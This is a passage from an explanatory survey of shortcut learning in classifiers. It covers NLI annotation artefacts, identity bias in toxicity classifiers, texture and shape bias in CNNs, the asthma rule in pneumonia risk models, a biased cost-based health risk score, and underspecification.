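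University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that, for certain biomarkers, the networks had accuracy scores of just over 80%, while the tumour grade alone gave about 75%. Pathologists assess the grade anyway, so the networks added about five percentage points for these biomarkers. One referee doubted that oncologists would accept even a 90% accurate prediction when they could order the standard test. Dawood and colleagues agreed that the networks should not replace laboratory tests, and suggested using them to decide which patients to test first.

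## Which irrelevant words and patterns do text classifiers use?

Text can also contain clues that should not determine a classifier's answer. The best-studied cases come from natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labelled "neutral"). Because the correct label depends on how the two sentences relate, the hypothesis alone should not be enough to predict it.

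### Hypotheses that give away the label

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains about 570,000 such pairs. Its makers took the premises from photo captions and asked crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, to write three hypotheses for each premise: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The makers of MultiNLI, a later dataset, used the same procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources.

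People who write many sentences to the same instructions develop habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) identified several. To write an entailed sentence, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral one, they added a plausible purpose or cause. To write a contradiction, they used a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have started some of these habits. For a premise about two dogs running through a field, they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed sentence, and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI.

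Researchers call such traces annotation artefacts, and some are single words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, counted 52 uses of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses, all in contradictions, and 108 uses of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions. Length is another clue, because neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short.

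Both teams measured how much these clues reveal by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone, which is called a partial-input baseline. They compared it with a majority-class baseline, which gives every example the most common label.

| Test set | Majority class | Hypothesis only, Gururangan and colleagues | Hypothesis only, Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
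| MultiNLI, same sources as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, other sources | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Poliak and colleagues tested the hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets, and it beat the majority-class score on six. The gains relative to that score were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets in which workers wrote the hypotheses themselves. Clues can come from automatically generated hypotheses as well as from people's writing habits. In one dataset, a program created hypotheses by replacing words with supposed paraphrases. Bad replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical as well as false, so poor grammar became a sign of "not entailed".

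In another dataset, the classifier scored 86.6% without the premise, higher than the best published result with it (80.6%). Many hypotheses in that dataset concern properties such as sentience, and the classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". These answers reflect general knowledge rather than a quirk of the data, but such examples are still a poor test of inference because a classifier can answer them without the premise.

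### What hiding the premise proves

The classifiers in the table never saw a premise, so their scores show only what clues the data contain. An ordinary NLI classifier sees both sentences and may or may not use the same clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a paper on models that judge why AI agents fail, interprets partial-input results in this limited way, but earlier papers often drew stronger conclusions.

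Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading NLI networks scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that these networks rely heavily on artefacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but the hard examples may also be more difficult in other ways. The network must also have used the premise in many of the hard SNLI examples, since it got 72.7% of them right with three possible labels.

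A more direct test is to change the premise and see whether the classifier's answer changes to match. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that simple classifiers got right, most of them likely to contain artefacts. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise by hand so that a different label became correct. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they replaced a premise that put the girl in a green field with one that put her on an ox in the Sahara, which changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

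RoBERTa is a network that first learns general patterns from a large body of text and is then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a particular task. It scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test and 73% on the 300 edited SNLI pairs. A network that ignored the premise would have kept the old label and failed nearly all the edited pairs. RoBERTa scored lowest, at 42%, on pairs that the edit changed from neutral to entailment. The results show that RoBERTa usually takes the premise into account, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

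Deleting the premise from the input of a network trained on full pairs gives a result that is hard to interpret. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), this deletion reduced accuracy on MultiNLI to 35.5% for BERT, an earlier network of the same type as RoBERTa, and to 35.2% for RoBERTa. Both figures are practically equal to the majority-class baseline, which might suggest that neither network uses clues in the hypothesis. But Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, argue that a network may respond to a missing premise as an unfamiliar kind of input. In that case, its answer is weak evidence of how it treats normal pairs.

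Elazar and colleagues replaced the premise with one from a randomly chosen example. Two unrelated sentences should be labeled neutral, so the researchers counted how often a network changed its answer after the swap when it had first labeled the pair entailment or contradiction. They checked 50 swapped MultiNLI pairs by hand, and the answer should have changed in all of them.

When the premise no longer had anything to do with the hypothesis, networks trained on MultiNLI changed their answer in only 47% to 82% of cases, depending on the network. The smaller version of RoBERTa changed 73% of its answers. On RTE, a smaller NLI dataset with weaker clues in its hypotheses, the networks changed 97% to 100% of their answers.

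Even when the data contained strong clues, networks did not always ignore part of the input. In reading comprehension, where a network must find the answer to a question in a passage, baselines given only part of the input beat the majority class by 32 to 71 percentage points. But networks trained on the full input changed their answer after more than 95% of the swaps. A partial-input baseline's score therefore cannot replace a test of the network itself.

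Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a network that only counts shared words would pass the swap test. Randomly paired sentences share few words, so the network would change its answer, as the test requires.

A low partial-input score does not prove that a dataset is free of artefacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding a code word to each premise and each hypothesis. If the premise had code A, the label was entailment when the hypothesis had code B, neutral when it had D, and contradiction when it had F. The other codes worked the same way, so every code word occurred equally often with all three labels. A classifier given only one of the sentences cannot use its code to predict the label, but a classifier given both can predict the label from the codes alone.

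They found a milder version of this in SNLI itself. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% on hypotheses alone and 74.6% with the last noun of the premise added, so it solved 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". The similar training examples were contradictions in which a child smiles at a camera. A person given only "camera" and the hypothesis would have no reason to call the two contradictory.

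### The word "not" in arguments

Annotation artefacts can make a network appear to reason almost as well as people. The argument reasoning comprehension task gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The other warrant, that they all do, would support the opposite claim.

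Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT on the task's 1,210 training examples. Over 20 runs, its median score was 71.2% and its best was 77%, close to the 79.8% average for people without training. The closeness surprised Niven and Kao, because the task requires knowledge about the world, such as what a monopoly is, that the examples do not supply.

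They looked for words that occur in one warrant of a pair but not the other. The share of examples in which this happens is the word's coverage, $\xi$, and the share of those in which the word is in the correct warrant is its productivity, $\pi$. The strongest such word was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61% over the whole dataset. Someone who always picks the warrant with "not", and guesses when the word does not separate the two, has an expected accuracy of

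$$\xi\,\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\xi) = 0.64 \times 0.61 + 0.18 \approx 0.57 .$$

On the test set, the productivity of "not" was only 52%, so a classifier using that word alone would score about 52%. The word therefore cannot explain BERT's score of 77%. Niven and Kao found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler networks did, and argue that it combined subtler cues.

BERT trained on the warrants alone, with no claim or reason, scored 71% in its best run. Adding the reason raised this by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. The paper adds these gains to the 71% to account for the full 77%. This argument is weak by itself because it compares the best runs of separately trained networks, and the networks that saw only part of the input may not have used the same cues as the one that saw all of it.

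Their balanced test is much stronger. They added a copy of every test example with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. For example, when the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each pair of warrants appears twice with opposite answers, so a network that doesn't use the claim scores 50%. BERT, trained on the original examples, averaged 50.4% on this test and never exceeded 53.3%.

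Niven and Kao conclude that BERT learned nothing about argument comprehension. Their result supports this for BERT trained on the original data, which gave it little training in connecting the claim to the warrant, but does not show what BERT could learn from better data. Training on negated examples raised the score above chance, though Niven and Kao attribute this to new word patterns that link claims and warrants.

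The designers of the task had nearly discovered the problem. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), they added mirrored examples to the training set, and their networks then did no better than guessing. They took this as a sign that nobody could solve the task just from which words occur. But they had not mirrored the test set, so a network trained on the original examples could still use word cues to do well on it.

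### Questions reduced to a single word

All these experiments remove or replace a whole sentence. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed words one at a time to see how little of the input a network needs. For an input $\mathbf{x}$ with predicted label $y$, they define the importance of the word $x_i$ as the confidence that the network loses without it:

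$$\text{importance}(x_i) = P_{\text{full}}(y) - P_{\text{without } x_i}(y),$$

where the two terms are the probabilities that the network assigns to $y$ when it sees the full input and when that one word is missing. Their method, input reduction, deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats this for as long as the answer stays the same.

Given a passage and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", a reading comprehension network correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments". It gave the same answer when the question was cut to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In an SNLI example, the premise described a man and a woman dancing in the street. The model still labeled the hypothesis a "contradiction" when it was cut to the single word "dancing".

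Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest part of each text for which the network still gave the same answer, then gave people both the full and shortened versions. They used only examples that the network had answered correctly, so its accuracy was 100% on both.

| Task | Average words left | People, full text | People, reduced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
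| Questions about a picture | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.5 | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | 1.5 | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 1.5 | 76.2 | 60.6 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the first row, where answers that partly overlap the correct one get partial credit. The average of 1.5 words is for SNLI as a whole.

Feng and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the networks' overconfidence on questions that make no sense, which nobody had trained them to recognise. The results therefore don't show that the network answered the original question about Tesla because of the word "did". Feng and colleagues then trained the networks further to be unsure about the reduced texts. Questions about a passage now shrank to an average of 5.0 words instead of 2.3, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. The Tesla question shrank only to "spend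 Astor money on?".

Some of the evidence concerns normal questions. A passage about the Super Bowl gave the places where two teams had practised, and the question was where the Broncos had. The procedure deleted "Broncos" first because it was the least important word to the network, although without it nobody can tell which team the question is about. The network answered the full question correctly but relied little on the word that determined the answer.

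Overconfidence also does not explain why different networks agree about fragments. When Feng and colleagues tested a second network with a different design on 150 reduced SNLI hypotheses, it chose the same label as the first network 81.3% of the time. Both networks may have learned the same associations between words and labels from SNLI.

### Comments that mention an identity

Irrelevant words can determine whose comments a website removes. Websites use toxicity classifiers to find comments so rude or disrespectful that they might drive people out of a discussion. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) examined classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

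Dixon and colleagues traced the problem to an imbalance in the training data. People often use the names of certain groups in insults, and the data contained too few harmless comments with the same words. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that 868 comments in the data Dixon and colleagues released contain the word "gay", and 57.4% of them are labeled "toxic". A classifier using only the presence of this word would be right most often if it labeled all 868 comments "toxic", but 370 of those labels would be wrong.

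The labels may all be correct. An abusive comment that contains "gay" really is abusive, and an SNLI hypothesis that contains "sleeping" may contradict its premise. The problem is how often the word and the label occur together, so checking the examples one by one would not reveal it.

Dixon and colleagues measured the bias with artificial sentences built around identity terms, which make groups easy to compare but are simpler than what people write online. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) used real comments that people had labelled with the identities mentioned. Its measures compare the classifier's scores across groups without fixing a threshold for "toxic", because the choice of threshold can change the results drastically.

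### Tests from 2026

Recent tests of fine-tuned text classifiers are rare, but *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) revisited NLI and toxicity with BERT and RoBERTa. For MultiNLI, it identified ten surface patterns that correlate with a label, such as a negation in the hypothesis, and edited each one out while trying to preserve the correct label. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa's on six. Neither network used the remaining pattern, although it was strongly associated with a label in the data. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the effect of any single pattern may be smaller than it appears.

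The toxicity test used CivilComments, a public collection of online comments with labels for eight identities. Combining each identity with "toxic" and "not toxic" gives 16 groups. BERT misclassified 7.4% of all comments but 41.0% of those in its worst group. RoBERTa misclassified 44.3% of the comments in its worst group.

These figures cover both groups of harmless comments, where an error is a false alarm, and groups of toxic comments, where an error is a miss. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Ravuru and Srivastava compared two versions of a method meant to weaken the link between identity and toxicity. For each of the eight identities, the same version was more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones.

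RoBERTa had more initial training than BERT, which seems to have helped with NLI but not with toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that better initial training makes a network depend less on superficial word patterns between sentences, but does not break the association between identity and toxicity in the comments used for fine-tuning. These results confirm the older findings with a more direct test. They do not show how classifiers built on newer networks behave, because BERT dates from 2018 and RoBERTa from 2019.

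## When is the input relevant but the logic wrong?

A good toxicity classifier would ignore the mention of an identity in a comment, because it is no evidence of abuse. Other errors involve evidence that a good classifier has to use, such as the words of a sentence, the surface of an animal or a patient's medical history. A classifier can combine such evidence wrongly, or correctly predict something slightly different from what was intended.

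### Ignoring how the parts fit together

In natural language inference, a premise often contains the words of a hypothesis that follows from it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Unlike the hypothesis-only classifiers, a network that follows this lexical overlap rule compares the two sentences, but it ignores word order and grammar.

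This rule fails on pairs like the earlier one about the actor and the doctor. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" entails "The managers helped the senators" but not "The senators helped the managers". Both hypotheses use only words from the premise, so the rule wrongly labels the second as entailed too.

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from such pairs. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each, choosing the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible. The overlap rule gives the right answer for half the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. They used only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because it was often unclear whether a non-entailment pair was neutral or contradictory.

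BERT, one of four networks trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% on the ordinary test and between 95% and 99% on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule works. Where the rule fails, BERT's accuracy depended on the grammar of the premise.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Yes | 100% |
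| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | No | 0% |
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | No | 0% |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | No | 6% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | No | 18% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | No | 39% |
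| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | No | 50% |

Each row gives the accuracy for all 1,000 pairs of that type. The other three networks did worse than BERT overall on the pairs that break the rule, averaging 1% to 11% accuracy depending on the network and the group of templates.

Guessing on odd sentences would score 50%, with errors in both directions, so it does not fully explain these networks' results. BERT's errors nearly all went one way. Crowd workers made errors in both directions, getting 75% of the pairs right when the hypothesis followed and 77% when it did not (76% overall). Three linguists got 97%. BERT's behaviour does not match the overlap rule perfectly, however, since a network that always applied the rule would have scored 0% in all of the last six rows.

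BERT probably had the information it needed. Other research had found that it could match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed the failure mostly to MultiNLI, which did little to train BERT to use this information. Among its 392,702 training pairs, they found 2,158 in which the overlap rule applies and is right, and 261 in which it applies and is wrong. The rule is right in 89% of the pairs it applies to, and wrong in fewer than one training pair in a thousand. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A network can handle those with another crude rule, that a missing negation means "contradiction", and keep the overlap rule for the rest.

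More pairs of the same kind would contain more exceptions, but the rule would still be right 89% of the time. McCoy and colleagues instead added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set. BERT then scored 100% on every part of the test and did no worse on MultiNLI.

The score overstates how much this repair fixed, because the new pairs came from the same templates as the test. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, BERT still got all the swapped sentences right, such as the one about the senators and the artist, but it failed on passives. When the added data contained only passives whose hypothesis follows, BERT got 0% right on passives whose hypothesis doesn't follow, and the reverse experiment gave the same result. It had apparently learned to give every passive the same answer. On a separate set of comparisons, such as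 whether a cat is nastier than a dog, the added data raised BERT's accuracy on short pairs that break the rule from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%.

### Pictures as loose parts

The parts of an object also have an arrangement, which an image classifier can ignore. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that have no other choice. Their BagNets look at a picture through small square patches and give each patch $p_i$ a score $s_c(p_i)$ for every category $c$, without regard to the rest of the picture. The score for the whole picture is the average over its $N$ patches,

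$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_c(p_i),$$

and the category with the highest score wins. The positions of the patches do not appear in the formula.

Brendel and Bethge give the example of a picture that shows only five separate wheels. A BagNet scores it higher for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, because each wheel adds evidence whether or not a frame connects it to anything. Wheels are relevant to recognising a bicycle, but so is the way they are connected, which the model ignores. A BagNet also classified a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the edges of some green cucumber slices looked like the edges of apples.

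Despite this limitation, BagNets do well on ordinary photographs. A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture's area, ranked the correct label among its top five categories for 87.6% of the ImageNet test pictures, compared with about 93% for a standard ResNet-50. Most ImageNet pictures can therefore be classified without knowing how their parts fit together.

That does not prove that ordinary networks ignore the arrangement, so Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16, a standard network from 2014, on pictures scrambled to roughly preserve their local details but destroy the overall layout. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. The scrambling preserves statistics computed inside a network, so it may keep more of what VGG-16 uses than of what people use.

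In another test, the researchers left the picture unscrambled and blanked out several separate parts of it, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the evidence lost by blanking them all together equals the sum of the separate losses, provided the parts are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks, which do combine distant parts to some extent.

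No amount of data would help a BagNet, because its design prevents it from using the arrangement of parts. A network that can use the arrangement would gain little from more ordinary photographs, because the wheels in them are usually attached to something, so the simpler rule rarely fails.

### Judging the right object by the wrong property

A classifier may also find the object but judge it by the wrong property, as with the cat that has an elephant's skin. That picture comes from an experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family that includes ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The researchers took pictures of objects and textures that four CNNs all classified correctly, and used software to give the objects those textures. This produced 1,280 pictures in 16 categories, and in most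 of them the shape and texture belonged to different categories.

ResNet-50 labelled a patch of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81% confidence and an ordinary photograph of the cat "tabby cat" with 71%. When the software combined the two, the network labelled the combined image "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence, and no kind of cat was among its three most confident labels.

The researchers summarised the answers by a shape bias:

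$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape or the texture}}.$$

The measure was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three networks scored between 17% and 43%. The measure leaves out answers that matched neither property. These were common because the software made many of the pictures hard for both people and networks to recognise.

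Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion because the transferred textures also carried colours and pieces of outline. They add that the software spread the texture over the background too, so it occupied more of the picture than the shape did. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on icons showing the outlines of the 16 objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

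Their more basic objection is that a conflict between two properties shows which one prevails, but not how much the network relies on either. A classifier might add up evidence from shape and texture, give texture slightly more weight, and be able to identify any animal from either one alone. It would call the cat with elephant skin an elephant, and its shape bias would be 0%, which would make it look wholly dependent on texture. Yet it would still recognise an ordinary cat after someone removed the texture.

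Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and colour by turning the pictures grey. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the shapes of the parts. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 pictures. In the table, 100% means that the change did not reduce accuracy.

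| | Shuffled 3 by 3 | Shuffled 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and are not inherently biased towards texture.

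The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks because the changes are not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a sample of pictures, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape, so a larger drop after the shuffle may partly reflect a harsher change. Shuffling also creates new edges where the squares meet, which could themselves impair a network's performance. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also report that networks did better when only shape remained than when only texture did, which supports their conclusion independently of this comparison.

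The comparison between people and networks is more reliable because both saw the same changed pictures. It confirms that the older kind of network depended on intact local detail much more than people do.

The dispute is partly about words. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape, so what they call reliance on texture can overlap with what Burgert and colleagues call reliance on local shape. Either description fits a network that recognises an animal's parts or surface but makes too little use of the whole. The experiments do not support the stronger claim that CNNs must work this way, because the same ResNet-50 design with modern training kept 62% of its accuracy after the finer shuffle.

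Training on more ordinary photographs would do little to correct the error, because cats in photographs have both the shape and the fur of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues instead gave every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%. Local details were no longer enough to identify the category. A BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels, trained and tested on the painted pictures, had the correct label among its top five for only 10% of them, compared with 70% for ordinary pictures.

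Changes to training can also help, as the modern ResNet-50 shows. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from longer training and more varied alterations of the training pictures. But some common alterations resemble the shuffle, so such networks may simply be more used to damaged pictures.

Whether reliance on texture is an error depends on the task. In aerial and satellite pictures, fields and housing estates differ more in their surface patterns than in their outlines. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on such pictures lost much more accuracy when the texture was smoothed. A rule based on texture is reasonable for these pictures but poor for telling a cat from an elephant.

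### Using a forecast to choose a treatment

An accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision if the decision changes the conditions that made the prediction accurate. In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One program in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

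Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the records than pneumonia patients in general, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Asthma is relevant to the decision, but as a sign of higher risk, because these patients are in much greater danger than others without hospital care.

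The same prediction can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma. Doctors send 900 of them to intensive care, where 5% die, and the other 100 to ordinary wards, where 15% die. That makes 45 + 15 = 60 deaths, or 6%, compared with 11% among patients without asthma. Suppose also that 30% of the patients with asthma would die if the hospital sent them home.

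A model that gives patients with asthma a 6% risk of death is correct. If the hospital keeps treating them as before, about 60 of the next 1,000 will die. But if it sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, all 1,000 will go home and 300 will die, because the prediction was for patients whom doctors treat aggressively, and the new policy takes that treatment away.

Statisticians distinguish the two quantities as

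$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.06 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\, do(\text{send home})\big) = 0.30.$$

$do(\text{send home})$ means sending all the patients home, whatever their doctors would have done. Ordinary training estimates the first quantity, but the decision requires the second, along with the corresponding risk in hospital. The difference would not appear on a held-out test set, because those patients also received the usual care. It also would not appear at another hospital whose doctors send people with asthma to intensive care.

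More records of the same kind would only make the 6% estimate more precise. Adding each patient's treatment to the data might not be enough either, because a model can hardly learn how patients with asthma fare at home if doctors almost never send them there. Randomly assigning care would address this directly, but Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical.

The project never put the asthma rule into practice. Its neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could see and change that weight. They assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but did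 not know what other such patterns the networks contained.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. They used a more flexible model that people can still read. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

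where $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline and each $f$ is a curve or grid that a doctor can inspect. This model was slightly more accurate than the others they tried, and again its term for asthma lowered the risk. An expert can set the term to zero or make it positive. But the records do not reveal how large the positive value should be, so the expert has to supply it. Other features in the data, such as wheezing, may also go along with asthma and carry some of the same pattern.

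The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract, adds heart disease to these conditions and says that nobody noticed the patterns in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had found no rules about them.

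People who knew the project explained why patients with asthma did better, but the data cannot confirm their explanation because its 46 features do not include treatment. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds another likely reason, that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. In both explanations, the lower death rate depends on care that sending these patients home could delay or remove.

### Predicting a substitute for the target

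In the pneumonia data, the label was at least the outcome that doctors wanted to prevent. Developers sometimes cannot measure what they care about, so they train a model to predict something related that is easier to record. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra help. The designers wanted to find the sickest patients, but the score predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

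Cost is a plausible substitute for medical need because sick people generally need more care, but it also depends on whether they can get that care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that health systems spend less on Black patients than on White patients because their access to care is unequal. A patient's predicted cost can therefore be low because of good health or poor access to care.

Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year on each chronic illness of a patient with good access to care and $800 on each illness of a patient with poor access. A perfect predictor of cost gives the same score to two patients who will each cost $8,000, even if one has good access and eight illnesses and the other has poor access and ten. If the programme admits only patients whose predicted cost is above $9,000, a patient with good access qualifies with ten illnesses, while a patient with poor access needs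 twelve.

The real difference was about this size. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the study compared the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Among patients scored as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Even when spending on the two groups was the same, more of the money for Black patients went to emergencies such as complications of diabetes.

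Of the patients whom the score selected for additional help, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise this share to 46.5%. Checking only how many Black patients were selected might not have revealed a problem, because they made up only about 12% of the patients in the study and so were already overrepresented among those selected. The researchers found the bias by comparing how sick patients of different races were when they had the same score.

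According to *dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the study, US health systems applied this software to 70 million patients a year, and it predicted costs accurately. It would have passed an ordinary held-out test, since the test labels were costs too. For the same reason, the error can occur without distribution shift. The score can keep predicting costs correctly for years while ranking patients wrongly by need.

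More data on costs would make the score a better predictor of cost, but the calculation above shows that even a perfect predictor would leave the bias in place. The developers would have to change the label, for example to the number of a patient's active chronic illnesses. That label is closer to the target, but a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has diagnosed. Obermeyer and colleagues searched the patients' records for signs of uncontrolled illness, which are harder to confuse with spending, but tests and diagnoses also require some access to care.

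## Why does training favour the wrong cue?

In the collection of cows and camels, 50 of the 1,000 pictures show an animal on the other's usual background. Without those 50, a rule based on the background and a rule that recognised the shape perfectly would both get every picture right, and they could have the same average loss and held-out test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different rules that do equally well on held-out data from the same source (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

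They distinguish underspecification from cases in which the cue improves accuracy on the training data. A dermatologist who circles a mole in ink may know something about the patient that the photograph does not show, so a classifier that ignores the ink loses accuracy. Every network trained on such pictures should then have the same fault of relying on the ink. When the training procedure is underspecified, several rules are equally accurate but only some use the intended signal, so networks trained in the same way may behave differently once conditions change.

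D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network already trained on a much bigger dataset. The table gives the average accuracy and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

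| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Objects in varied settings and positions | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

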